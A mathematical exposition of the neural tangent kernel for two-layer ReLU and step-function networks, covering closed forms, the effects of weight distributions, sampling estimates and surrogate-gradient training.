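$$H_{\text{out}}(x,x')=\mathbb E_\rho\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big],$$

$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=x\cdot x'\;\mathbb E_\rho\big[a^2\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0,\;w\cdot x'>0\}\big].$$

Here $\mathbb E_\rho$ is the average over neurons, and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each part is named after the layer whose training produces it, but $H_{\text{out}}$ contains only the input weights, and the size of $H_{\text{in}}$ depends on the output weights.

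*A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao et al., 2020) defines both parts of the kernel for an arbitrary neuron distribution, so the formulas hold throughout training.

The kernel depends on $a$ only through $a^2$, so the sign of $a$ doesn't affect it. The bilevel paper uses this in a mirrored initialization, which pairs neurons with opposite output weights so that their contributions to the output cancel. The network's output starts at exactly zero, but its kernel is as large as it would be without the cancellation.

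### Two moments for each direction

Write the input weights as a length times a direction, $w=|w|u$ with $|u|=1$. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)=|w|\,\sigma(u\cdot x).$$

The length has no effect on whether the neuron is active. Let $P$ be the distribution of the directions $u$. Let $M_w(u)$ be the average of $|w|^2$ over the neurons that point in direction $u$, and $M_a(u)$ the average of $a^2$ over the same neurons. Then

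$$H_{\text{out}}(x,x')=\int M_w(u)\,\sigma(u\cdot x)\,\sigma(u\cdot x')\,P(du),$$

$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=x\cdot x'\int M_a(u)\,\mathbf 1\{u\cdot x>0,\;u\cdot x'>0\}\,P(du).$$

The kernel therefore depends only on the two directional moments $M_w$ and $M_a$, each multiplied by the share of neurons in that direction. Ten neurons with $a^2=1$ contribute as much to $H_{\text{in}}$ as one neuron with $a^2=10$ in the same direction. The kernel does not depend on the correlation between $a$ and $|w|$ within a direction, or on the shape of their distributions beyond these moments. Both moments change during mean-field training.

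The network's output depends on a different moment, the average of $a|w|$ in each direction, so two networks can have the same kernel and compute different functions, as with the mirrored initialization. Networks that compute the same function can also have different kernels. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by $c>0$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, but multiplies the neuron's share of $H_{\text{out}}$ by $c^2$ and divides its share of $H_{\text{in}}$ by $c^2$.

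### The closed form for evenly spread directions

If the directions are uniform on the sphere in at least two dimensions, and $M_w$ and $M_a$ are the same in every direction, the integrals reduce to plane geometry.

Only the component of $w$ in the plane of $x$ and $x'$ affects $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$. By symmetry, this component is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. Place $x$ at angle 0, $x'$ at angle $\varphi$ and the component of $w$ at angle $\psi$. The neuron is active on an input if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, so it is active on both inputs when $\psi$ lies between $\varphi-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. This arc has length $\pi-\varphi$, so

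$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=\mathbb E[a^2]\;x\cdot x'\;\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

For $H_{\text{out}}$, the average squared length of the component matters too. Each of the $D$ orthogonal directions carries an equal share of $|w|^2$ on average, and the plane contains two of them, so the average is $2\,\mathbb E|w|^2/D$. Hence

$$H_{\text{out}}(x,x')=\frac{2\,\mathbb E|w|^2}{D}\,|x||x'|\,\frac1{2\pi}\int_{\varphi-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\psi\,\cos(\psi-\varphi)\,d\psi.$$

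The product of cosines equals $\frac12[\cos\varphi+\cos(2\psi-\varphi)]$, and the integral equals $\frac12[\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi]$. Adding the two parts gives

$$H_\rho(x,x')=\frac{|x||x'|}{2\pi}\Big\{\frac{\mathbb E|w|^2}{D}\big[\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big]+\mathbb E[a^2]\,(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\Big\}.$$

The only free numbers are the average of $a^2$ and the average of $|w|^2$ per coordinate.

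The two functions of the angle, $J_0=\pi-\varphi$ and $J_1=\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi$, belong to a family called arc-cosine kernels. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, define the kernel of order $n$ as twice a Gaussian average and obtain

$$k_n(x,x')=\frac1\pi|x|^n|x'|^n J_n(\varphi).$$

The averages in the tangent kernel are therefore $\frac12 k_1$ and $\frac12 k_0$. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) writes out the factor of $\frac12$ in both. Setting $x=x'$ is a quick check for a missing half, because the full kernel must then equal $\frac12|x|^2\big(\mathbb E|w|^2/D+\mathbb E[a^2]\big)$.

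The plane argument does not require Gaussian weights. In *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017) proved that the formula for $H_{\text{out}}$ holds for every rotationally symmetric weight density with finite variance, by showing that the kernel solves the same differential equation in $\varphi$ for all such densities.

They also proved an approximate version for weights that are not rotationally symmetric. If the coordinates of $w$ are independent, with mean zero and a finite absolute third moment, $H_{\text{out}}$ approaches the same formula as the input dimension grows. The proof uses the central limit theorem, so it requires that no single coordinate of the input dominate. Their measurements on face images and speech recordings suggest that such data meet this condition.

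Inputs with a single nonzero coordinate violate this condition. For example, suppose $x=(1,0,\dots,0)$ and $x'=(0,1,0,\dots,0)$, and each weight is drawn uniformly from $[-\sqrt3,\sqrt3]$, so it has variance 1. Then $H_{\text{out}}$ is the square of the average ReLU output, $(\sqrt3/4)^2\approx0.188$, but the closed form gives $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$, however large $D$ is.

### Gaussian weights and inputs 60 degrees apart

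If $a$ and the coordinates of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, both free numbers equal 1 and

$$H_{\rho_0}(x,x')=\frac{|x||x'|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\varphi+2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big].$$

This is the standard ReLU tangent kernel of the lazy regime. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) gives it in the same two parts and notes that mean-field kernels form a broader class, which includes this one as the case of independent Gaussians. The kernel's kink at $\varphi=0$ controls how quickly training removes fine-grained errors.

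Now take two unit inputs at 60 degrees in a network without biases. With $\varphi=\pi/3$, $\sin\varphi\approx0.8660$ and $\cos\varphi=\frac12$,

$$H_{\text{out}}=\frac{0.8660+2.0944\cdot0.5}{6.2832}\approx0.3045,\qquad H_{\text{in}}=\frac12\cdot\frac13\approx0.1667.$$

The total is about 0.471, compared with 1 at equal inputs, where each part is $\frac12$. So if the residual is zero at one of these two inputs, training on the other changes the output at the first about 47 percent as fast as the output at the input being trained on.

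This ratio depends on the sizes of the weights in the two layers, but for any weight distribution with evenly spread directions it lies between $\frac13$, the value from $H_{\text{in}}$ alone, and $0.3045/0.5\approx0.61$, the value from $H_{\text{out}}$ alone. A common initialization gives each input weight variance $1/d$, so that $|w|^2\approx1$. With 100 inputs and $\mathbb E[a^2]=1$, $H_{\text{out}}$ is then a hundred times smaller than before and the ratio is 0.336, so training changes the network's output almost entirely through the input weights.

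The rescaling by $c$ has a similar effect. Doubling every $w$ and halving every $a$ in the standard Gaussian network leaves its output unchanged, but the kernel value rises from 0.471 to 1.260 at 60 degrees and from 1 to 2.125 at equal inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* that the sizes of the initial weights also affect how smooth the fitted function is between data points.

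### Biases and unequal variances

Biases reduce the angle between inputs. For unit inputs at 60 degrees, the extended inputs have squared length 2 and inner product 1.5, so $\cos\varphi=0.75$ and $\varphi$ is about 41 degrees. If the biases are standard Gaussian like the weights, the kernel is $0.788+0.577=1.365$, compared with 2 when the inputs are equal. The ratio of these values is 0.68, up from 0.47 without biases. Opposite unit inputs, which are 180 degrees apart, have extended inputs 90 degrees apart.

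Often the biases start with a different variance from the weights, or at zero, and the extended weights are then no longer rotationally symmetric. The closed form survives with a small change. Let $w$ be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, independent of $a$. The numbers $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ are jointly Gaussian, and the kernel depends only on their variances and correlation. *Guiding Neural Network Initialization via Marginal Likelihood Maximization* (2020) uses this fact to handle weights and biases together. The variances and correlation are those that standard Gaussian weights would give for the stretched inputs $\Sigma^{1/2}x$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}x'$. With $\varphi_\Sigma$ for the angle between these stretched inputs, an angle that *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (2019) also uses,

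$$H_{\text{out}}=\frac{|\Sigma^{1/2}x|\,|\Sigma^{1/2}x'|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\varphi_\Sigma+(\pi-\varphi_\Sigma)\cos\varphi_\Sigma\big],\qquad H_{\text{in}}=\mathbb E[a^2]\;x\cdot x'\;\frac{\pi-\varphi_\Sigma}{2\pi}.$$

The factor $x\cdot x'$ in $H_{\text{in}}$ comes from differentiating with respect to $w$, so it uses the original inputs whatever the distribution of $w$. If the biases start at zero and are then trained, $\varphi_\Sigma$ is the angle between the inputs without the extra coordinate, but $x\cdot x'$ still includes the 1 that this coordinate adds. At 60 degrees the kernel is $0.3045+1.5\cdot\frac13\approx0.80$, compared with 1.5 at equal inputs.

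Some papers, including Velikanov and Yarotsky's, write the bias as $s_b\beta$, where $s_b$ is a fixed number and $\beta$ is a standard Gaussian, and train $\beta$. The extra coordinate is then $s_b$ instead of 1, and the extended input $(x,s_b)$ replaces $x$ everywhere, including in $x\cdot x'$.

### All neurons in one half-space

Gradient descent in the mean-field regime moves neurons toward directions that reduce the loss, so their directions don't stay evenly spread. For an extreme example, we return to two dimensions without biases, with $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(\frac12,\frac{\sqrt3}2)$ at 60 degrees. If we start from standard Gaussian neurons and reflect every $w$ with a negative first coordinate, then $w\cdot x_1>0$ for all neurons.

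The reflection changes no lengths or output weights and leaves the second-moment matrix $\mathbb E[ww^{\mathsf T}]$ equal to the identity, but it changes the kernel. It doubles the density of neurons on the positive side. Only those neurons contribute to kernel values involving $x_1$, so all these values double, with $H_\rho(x_1,x_1)$ becoming 2 and $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)$ becoming 0.942.

The neurons that were active on $x_2$ but not on $x_1$ are gone, and the remaining neurons have twice the weight, so $H_\rho(x_2,x_2)=0.804+0.667=1.471$. Two inputs of equal length now have different values of $H_\rho(x,x)$, which the closed form does not allow for any choice of its two numbers. If the network were trained on only one of the two inputs, the error on that input would shrink faster for $x_1$ than for $x_2$.

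No neuron is active at $-x_1$, so $H_\rho(-x_1,-x_1)=0$ and small changes in the parameters don't alter the output there. If $-x_1$ is a training input with a nonzero target, its error stays the same until training on other inputs turns some neuron's weights far enough to make it active at $-x_1$. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 at every unit input, so under that kernel the error at $-x_1$ would shrink as easily as any other.

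### Neurons clustered on a few directions

If all neurons point in one of $K$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$, with a share $p_k$ in direction $u_k$, the integrals become sums:

$$H_\rho(x,x')=\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,\mathbf 1\{u_k\cdot x>0,\,u_k\cdot x'>0\}\,\Big[M_w(u_k)\,(u_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x')+M_a(u_k)\,x\cdot x'\Big].$$

Suppose the averages are the same as in the Gaussian example, $\mathbb E|w|^2=2$ and $\mathbb E[a^2]=1$, but half the neurons point at $-45$ degrees and half at 105 degrees, measured from $x_1$. The first group is active only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$. Each input then has $H_\rho(x,x)=\frac12\cdot2\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot1=1$, as in the Gaussian case, but $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)=0$. Training on one input therefore has no effect on the network's output at the other, although the inputs are only 60 degrees apart.

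If instead all neurons point at 30 degrees, halfway between the inputs, every neuron is active on both. The kernel is $1.5+1=2.5$ for each input with itself and $1.5+0.5=2$ between the two inputs, a ratio of 0.8. The following table compares these distributions, together with a Gaussian whose weights have variance 1.6 along $x_1$ and 0.4 perpendicular to it. All five have the same averages of $|w|^2$ and $a^2$.

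| Input weights | $H_\rho(x_1,x_1)$ | $H_\rho(x_2,x_2)$ | $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)$ | $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)$ divided by $\sqrt{H_\rho(x_1,x_1)H_\rho(x_2,x_2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 0.471 | 0.47 |
| Stretched Gaussian | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.613 | 0.58 |
| Half-space $w\cdot x_1>0$ | 2 | 1.471 | 0.942 | 0.55 |
| Clusters at −45° and 105° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One cluster at 30° | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.80 |

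Clustering also limits the rank of the kernel matrix. On the inputs where a cluster is active, $u_k\cdot x$ is a linear combination of the coordinates of $x$, so the cluster adds a matrix of rank at most $D$, and the whole matrix has rank at most $KD$. If there are more than $KD$ training inputs, the matrix is singular, and some combinations of residuals stop shrinking unless the neurons leave their clusters. The fixed infinite-width kernel of Jacot and colleagues has no such limit.

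Training produces such clusters in some settings. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 ReLU neurons on four data points with one-dimensional inputs, using large initial weights and weight decay. The network fitted the data within a few hundred epochs, while its neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. By epoch 80,000, the directions of $(w,b)$ had gathered into tight groups, and the fitted function had moved close to the target, a sum of two ReLUs. They treat the kernel as nearly constant during the initial fit, so the Gaussian closed form describes that stage well but the end of training poorly.

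*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports a faster change. In a two-layer ReLU network, the matrix of $H_{\text{out}}$ on the training inputs was close to rank 2 after only 5 steps, and also after 40. The matrix would have rank exactly 2 if the neurons had formed two clusters, but its eigenvalues alone don't prove that they had. ReLU outputs are never negative, so $H_{\text{out}}$ has one large eigenvalue even for Gaussian weights.

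### Computing the kernel by sampling

If the kernel has no closed form for the weight distribution, or if the neurons come from a trained network, a program can average over the neurons instead. Let $X$ be the $n\times D$ matrix of inputs, with a column of ones if the network has biases, and let $W$ be the $N\times D$ matrix of input weights.

1. Draw $N$ neurons $(a_i,w_i)$ from $\rho$, or take them from the network.
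2. Compute $Z=XW^{\mathsf T}$, whose entry $Z_{ji}$ is the activation input of neuron $i$ on example $j$.
3. Form $S_{ji}=\max(Z_{ji},0)$ and $G_{ji}=a_i\,\mathbf 1\{Z_{ji}>0\}$.
4. Then $H_{\text{out}}=\frac1N SS^{\mathsf T}$, and $H_{\text{in}}$ is the entry-by-entry product of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $\frac1N GG^{\mathsf T}$.

The tangent kernel that an automatic-differentiation framework computes for a network under mean-field scaling must be multiplied by $N$ before it can be compared with the result.

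The four-neuron network from the previous section is a convenient first test because it has no randomness. The program should reproduce the network's initial kernel table and split the value 1.75 at $x_1=1$ into $H_{\text{out}}=0.75$ and $H_{\text{in}}=1$.

A program can check the closed form by sampling $N$ standard Gaussian neurons. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, note that the sampled kernel differs from its average by order $1/\sqrt N$. The constant follows from the closed forms. For the inputs at 60 degrees, the variance of one neuron's contribution to $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)$ involves $\mathbb E[\sigma(w\cdot x_1)^2\sigma(w\cdot x_2)^2]$, which is half of the arc-cosine kernel of order 2 and equals 0.707. The full variance is 1.04, so the typical error is $1.02/\sqrt N$. At equal inputs it is $1.73/\sqrt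 N$. With 10,000 neurons, the program should return 0.471 give or take 0.010 for the inputs at 60 degrees, and 1 give or take 0.017 for equal inputs. Results near 0.94 and 2 suggest that the factor of one half is missing.

These error estimates require finite fourth moments of $a$ and $w$. For heavier-tailed weights, the average still converges if the variance is finite, but a few neurons with very large weights can dominate it, and the error shrinks more slowly.

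The same comparison measures how far a trained network has moved from the Gaussian form. We compute the sampled kernel from the trained neurons and insert their averages of $|w|^2/D$ and $a^2$ into the closed form. If the two kernels differ by much more than the sampling error, the neurons are no longer spread evenly over directions, or their sizes now depend on direction.

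## Computing the kernel for step-function networks

A step-function neuron outputs $a$ when $w\cdot x>0$ and 0 otherwise. As in the ReLU calculation, $x$ and $w$ include the extra coordinate if the network has biases. The output-weight part of the kernel is simpler than for ReLU. The input-weight part depends on how one treats the step's derivative, which is zero away from the boundary $w\cdot x=0$ and undefined on it.

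### The share of neurons active on both inputs

The product $\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')$ is 1 if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore the share of neurons active on both. For evenly spread directions, the ReLU derivation already found the arc of such directions, which has length $\pi-\varphi$ out of $2\pi$. Hence

$$H_{\text{out}}(x,x')=\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

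The kernel is $\frac12$ at equal inputs, $\frac13$ at 60 degrees and 0 at opposite inputs. It does not depend on the output weights or on the lengths $|w|$, $|x|$ and $|x'|$. Cho and Saul define the same kernel as twice the average, or $1-\varphi/\pi$. *Steps Toward Deep Kernel Methods from Infinite Neural Networks* (2015) omits the factor $1/2\pi$ and states that no analytic solution exists unless the weights are Gaussian. But the step function does not require Gaussian weights, because only the direction of $w$ matters. Even weights with infinite variance give the same formula if their directions are uniformly distributed.

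For any other distribution, $H_{\text{out}}$ is still the share of neurons active on both inputs. In the half-space example, where every neuron is active on $x_1$ and the second input lies 60 degrees away, $H_{\text{out}}(x_1,x_1)=1$ and the other entries are $\frac23$. The kernel can be computed from samples by replacing $\max(Z_{ji},0)$ with $\mathbf 1\{Z_{ji}>0\}$ in the ReLU recipe. Each estimate is a proportion, so its typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a true value $p$. With 10,000 neurons, the error at 60 degrees is about 0.005.

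Without biases, a step network has the same output at $x$ and $2x$, so it cannot fit different targets at these two inputs, and their kernel matrix is singular. Adding biases removes the problem because it is equivalent to appending a 1 to each input. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ become $(1,0,1)$ and $(2,0,1)$, which are 18 degrees apart, and the kernel value between them falls from 0.5 to 0.449.

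The step kernel separates nearby inputs much more sharply than the ReLU kernel. The mean squared difference between the neurons' activations at two inputs is $H(x,x)+H(x',x')-2H(x,x')$. For the step it equals $\varphi/\pi$, and for a ReLU with standard Gaussian weights and unit inputs it is about $\varphi^2/2$. For inputs one degree apart, the values are 0.0056 and 0.00015. Cho and Saul describe the geometry of their kernels as curved surfaces with a well-defined metric. The step kernel is the only member of the family that does not fit this description.

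### Ordinary gradients leave the kernel fixed

Suppose the training set is finite and no training input lies exactly on a neuron's boundary. A small enough change in $w$ does not move the boundary across any training input, so no training output changes. The gradient with respect to $w$ is therefore zero, and gradient descent trains only the output weights, as in the random feature method. The kernel keeps exactly its initial value throughout training, at any width and under either scaling.

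The output weights do move differently under the two scalings. With the usual learning rates,

$$\dot a=\mathbb E[r\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]\quad\text{(mean-field)},\qquad \dot a=\frac1{\sqrt N}\,\mathbb E[r\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]\quad\text{(NTK)}.$$

The factor in front of the sum over neurons makes up for this difference, so in both cases

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H_{\text{out}}(x,x')\,r(x')\big].$$

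Under mean-field scaling, the neuron distribution $\rho$ changes by an amount of order one because $a$ changes, but the network learns no features. A change in $\rho$ therefore does not necessarily change the kernel.

The only remaining difference is the random initial output under NTK scaling, which has variance $\mathbb E[a^2]/2$ at every input. Part of this output remains after training at inputs away from the data. Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, point out that training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network amounts to Gaussian process regression, which conditions the random initial function on the training data. Mirrored initialization starts the output at zero, so both scalings then give the same function throughout training.

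For two training inputs 60 degrees apart, the kernel matrix has $\frac12$ on the diagonal and $\frac13$ off it, so its eigenvalues are $\frac56$ and $\frac16$. The average of the two errors therefore shrinks five times as fast as their difference. For the standard ReLU kernel, the ratio is 2.8.

### Treating the derivative as a delta function

The zero gradient discards information, since moving a boundary far enough does change the loss. If the inputs have a smooth distribution and the loss is an average over all of it, even a small rotation of the boundary sweeps past some inputs, and the loss changes in proportion. The gradient of this averaged loss is not zero. To write it down, replace the step's derivative by the delta function $\delta(z)$, which is zero for $z\neq0$ and has total integral 1:

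$$\dot w=a\,\mathbb E\big[r(x)\,\delta(w\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

Only inputs on the neuron's boundary contribute. The input-weight part of the kernel becomes

$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=x\cdot x'\;\mathbb E_\rho\big[a^2\,\delta(w\cdot x)\,\delta(w\cdot x')\big].$$

Let $w$ be standard Gaussian and independent of $a$. The average of the two delta functions is the joint probability density of $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ at the point $(0,0)$. These two numbers are jointly Gaussian with variances $|x|^2$ and $|x'|^2$ and covariance $|x||x'|\cos\varphi$, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is $|x|^2|x'|^2\sin^2\varphi$. The density at the origin is $1/(2\pi|x||x'|\sin\varphi)$. Multiplying by $x\cdot x'=|x||x'|\cos\varphi$ gives

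$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=\mathbb E[a^2]\,\frac{\cot\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

With $\mathbb E[a^2]=1$, this is about 0.092 at 60 degrees, compared with 0.333 for $H_{\text{out}}$. It is zero at 90 degrees and negative at larger angles, because turning a boundary to raise the output at one input then lowers it at the other. It grows without limit as $\varphi$ goes to 0.

A steep smooth activation shows how the infinity arises. Eilers and colleagues use the error function $\operatorname{erf}(mz)$, which approaches the sign function as the steepness $m$ grows. The sign function jumps from $-1$ to 1, twice the height of the step's jump, so its input-weight part is four times the step's. In step form, the activation is $\frac12[1+\operatorname{erf}(mz)]$, and their result gives, for unit inputs,

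$$H_{\text{in}}=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{2\pi}\,\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{(1+\frac1{2m^2})^2-\cos^2\varphi}}.$$

| Steepness $m$ | $H_{\text{in}}$ at 60° | $H_{\text{in}}$ at 10° | $H_{\text{in}}$ at 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.288 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.590 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.867 | 3.18 |
| Delta limit | 0.092 | 0.903 | infinite |

At equal inputs, the value grows like $m/2\pi$. Luo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the activation's derivative is square-integrable on bounded intervals. The step function's derivative is a delta function, whose square has no finite integral, and the diagonal of the kernel is an average of that square.

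A finite network approaches the limit slowly if the activation is steep. With $m=20$ and unit inputs 60 degrees apart, fewer than one neuron in 500 has both $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ within $1/m$ of zero, and the other neurons add little. In simulations by Eilers and colleagues, with up to 1,000 neurons in each of two hidden layers, the kernels converged as the width grew, but more slowly for larger $m$.

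### Short weight vectors turn faster

To see which moment the delta term needs, write $w=|w|u$. Stretching the argument of a delta function by $|w|$ divides it by $|w|$, so

$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=x\cdot x'\int M_{a/w}(u)\,\delta(u\cdot x)\,\delta(u\cdot x')\,P(du),$$

where $M_{a/w}(u)$ is the average of $a^2/|w|^2$ over the neurons pointing in direction $u$. One factor of $1/|w|$ appears because a given change in $w$ rotates a short vector through a larger angle. The other appears because the loss is more sensitive to the weights of such a neuron, for the same reason. Doubling every $w$ leaves the output of a step network unchanged but divides $H_{\text{in}}$ by four. The choice of initial variance therefore matters a great deal. With variance $1/d$ per weight, 100 inputs and no biases, $H_{\text{in}}$ at 60 degrees is 9.2 instead of 0.092, and it dwarfs $H_{\text{out}}$.

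If the directions are evenly spread, $M_{a/w}$ is the same in every direction and $D>2$, the integral gives

$$H_{\text{in}}=(D-2)\;\mathbb E\Big[\frac{a^2}{|w|^2}\Big]\,\frac{\cot\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

For standard Gaussian weights, $\mathbb E[1/|w|^2]=1/(D-2)$, which recovers the earlier formula. When $D=2$, no direction is perpendicular to two non-parallel inputs, so the whole Gaussian value comes from neurons with $w$ near zero. If every neuron had $|w|=1$, the term would be zero for all such pairs.

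### Finite datasets and smooth distributions

For a finite dataset, the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix correspond to each training input paired with itself. In the delta limit, these entries are infinite while the others stay finite. The network then fits each training target immediately, without changing its output anywhere else.

Suppose two unit inputs are 60 degrees apart, both with target 1, and the network has the steep smooth activation and standard Gaussian neurons. Halfway between the inputs, kernel regression predicts 1.02 for $m=2$, 0.34 for $m=20$ and 0.04 for $m=200$. The step kernel with frozen input weights predicts exactly 1. Restoring the missing derivative literally therefore makes the kernel useless for regression.

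A smooth distribution of inputs behaves differently, because the probability of drawing the same input twice is zero. Only the average of the kernel over $x'$ matters, and the kernel grows like $1/\varphi$ as the angle $\varphi$ between $x$ and $x'$ shrinks. In $k$ dimensions, the amount of data at angle $\varphi$ from $x$ grows like $\varphi^{k-1}$, so the average contains the integral of $\varphi^{k-2}$. Near zero, this integral is finite if $k\ge2$ and diverges logarithmically if $k=1$. For Gaussian weights, the average is therefore finite with at least two input dimensions if the network has biases, or three if it doesn't, since the length of the input then has no effect. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in three dimensions, the average of $|H_{\text{in}}(x,x')|$ over $x'$ is $\mathbb E[a^2]/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16 for $\mathbb E[a^2]=1$.

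Velikanov and Yarotsky study activations $\max(z,0)^q$ with $q>0$ and find a diagonal singularity of the form $\varphi^{2q-1}$. Their result does not cover $q=0$, but letting $q$ go to 0 gives the same $1/\varphi$. The eigenvalues should then fall off like $n^{-(1-1/d)}$, which again shrinks only if $d\ge2$.

Which conclusion holds depends on which limit is taken first. With $n$ training examples and steepness $m$, an example's own residual contributes about $m/(2\pi n)$ to the rate at which that residual shrinks. For $m=20$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is 0.003, far below the 0.16 that the rest of the sphere can contribute, so the dataset behaves like a smooth distribution. If $m$ grows while $n$ stays fixed, the kernel's diagonal dominates and the network memorises its examples.

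### The singular kernel as a classifier

The collapsed regression still has a usable sign. For large $m$ and unit inputs, the kernel matrix is close to $\frac{m}{2\pi}\mathbb E[a^2]$ times the identity, so its inverse is close to a small multiple of the identity and the prediction is approximately

$$f(x)\approx\frac{2\pi}{m\,\mathbb E[a^2]}\sum_j H(x,x_j)\,y_j.$$

The prefactor shrinks to zero, but the sign of the sum does not change. Eilers and colleagues proved this for networks of any depth with labels $\pm1$ and inputs on a sphere, provided the sum is nonzero at almost every input. The trained network then classifies an input by a weighted vote of the training labels, where an example's weight grows without limit as its distance from the input shrinks.

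A classifier is consistent if it approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow. An earlier theorem shows that such a vote is consistent if its weights scale as 1/r^d, where r is the distance and d is the input dimension. Eilers and colleagues found an exponent of 1 for one hidden layer and, for deeper networks, an exponent that rises towards 2 without reaching it. The theorem therefore applies only in a trivial case, and they suspect that the classifier is not consistent in general. In high dimensions there are so many distant examples that they outvote the near ones when the weights fall off as slowly as 1/r.

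### Surrogate gradients

In practice, people who train networks with step-like activations keep the step when computing the output but replace its derivative with a smooth bounded function $\tilde\sigma$, rather than zero or a delta function, when computing the update. This is called surrogate gradient learning or straight-through estimation. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual choice of $\tilde\sigma$ as the derivative of a sigmoid or similar function that resembles the step. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), this is the dominant method for training large spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by all-or-none pulses. One such network, QKFormer, reaches 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet image classification with about 65 million parameters.

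For a two-layer network, the update is $\dot w=a\,\mathbb E[r(x')\,\tilde\sigma(w\cdot x')\,x']$. The output still responds to $w$ through the true step, which contributes a delta function. The kernel therefore has one factor of each kind:

$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=x\cdot x'\;\mathbb E_\rho\big[a^2\,\delta(w\cdot x)\,\tilde\sigma(w\cdot x')\big].$$

Here $x$ is the input at which the output changes and $x'$ is the training input. One delta function has a finite average even at equal inputs. If $w$ is standard Gaussian and $\tilde\sigma(z)=e^{-z^2}/\sqrt\pi$, the derivative of $\frac12[1+\operatorname{erf}(z)]$, the formulas of Eilers and colleagues give

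$$H_{\text{in}}(x,x')=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{2\pi}\,\frac{|x'|\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{|x'|^2\sin^2\varphi+\frac12}}.$$

Without the $\frac12$ under the root, this would be $\cot\varphi/2\pi$ again. For unit inputs and $\mathbb E[a^2]=1$, its value is 0.225 when the inputs are equal and 0.071 when they are 60 degrees apart. In the two-point regression with both targets equal to 1, the prediction halfway between the inputs is 1.02, so it no longer collapses there.

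The kernel is no longer symmetric. For two inputs of lengths 1 and 2, 60 degrees apart, training on the longer one changes the output at the shorter one at a rate of 0.085 per unit of residual, while training on the shorter one changes the output at the longer one at a rate of 0.071. With an asymmetric kernel, the loss can rise during training. Eilers and colleagues therefore assume in their convergence theorem that the average of the kernel matrix and its transpose has only positive eigenvalues, a condition one can check numerically for a given dataset.

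*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites a description of the method as gradient descent on a virtual surrogate loss, but this can only be loosely true of the update above. If $\dot a$ and $\dot w$ were the components of a gradient, the derivative of $\dot a$ with respect to $w$ would equal the derivative of $\dot w$ with respect to $a$. On a finite dataset, the first is zero almost everywhere and the second is not. The mean-field convergence theorems assume a gradient flow, so they do not cover surrogate training. The input weights still move, so under mean-field scaling the kernel changes and the network can learn features.

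$\tilde\sigma$ sets the strength of the new term. At equal inputs, only its value at zero matters: for Gaussian weights, $H_{\text{in}}(x,x)=\mathbb E[a^2]\,|x|\,\tilde\sigma(0)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Making the surrogate $k$ times as steep and $k$ times as high multiplies this by $k$. This agrees with simulations by Zenke and Vogels, in which the scale of the surrogate mattered much more than its shape. In deeper networks the error compounds, because the gradient contains one surrogate factor per layer. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses this with sigmoid neurons, whose true gradient is available for comparison, and finds that the surrogate's slope changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

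For smooth activations under NTK scaling, Eilers and colleagues proved that the surrogate kernel stays within order $1/\sqrt N$ of its limit throughout training. They have no such proof for the sign function. A finite sign network has no tangent kernel to track because its output at a given input changes only in jumps. They instead used simulations to test how well the limiting surrogate kernel predicts sign networks. They trained 500 networks, each with two hidden layers of 500 sign neurons, on 15 points of the unit circle for 30,000 steps, and compared them with kernel regression using that kernel.

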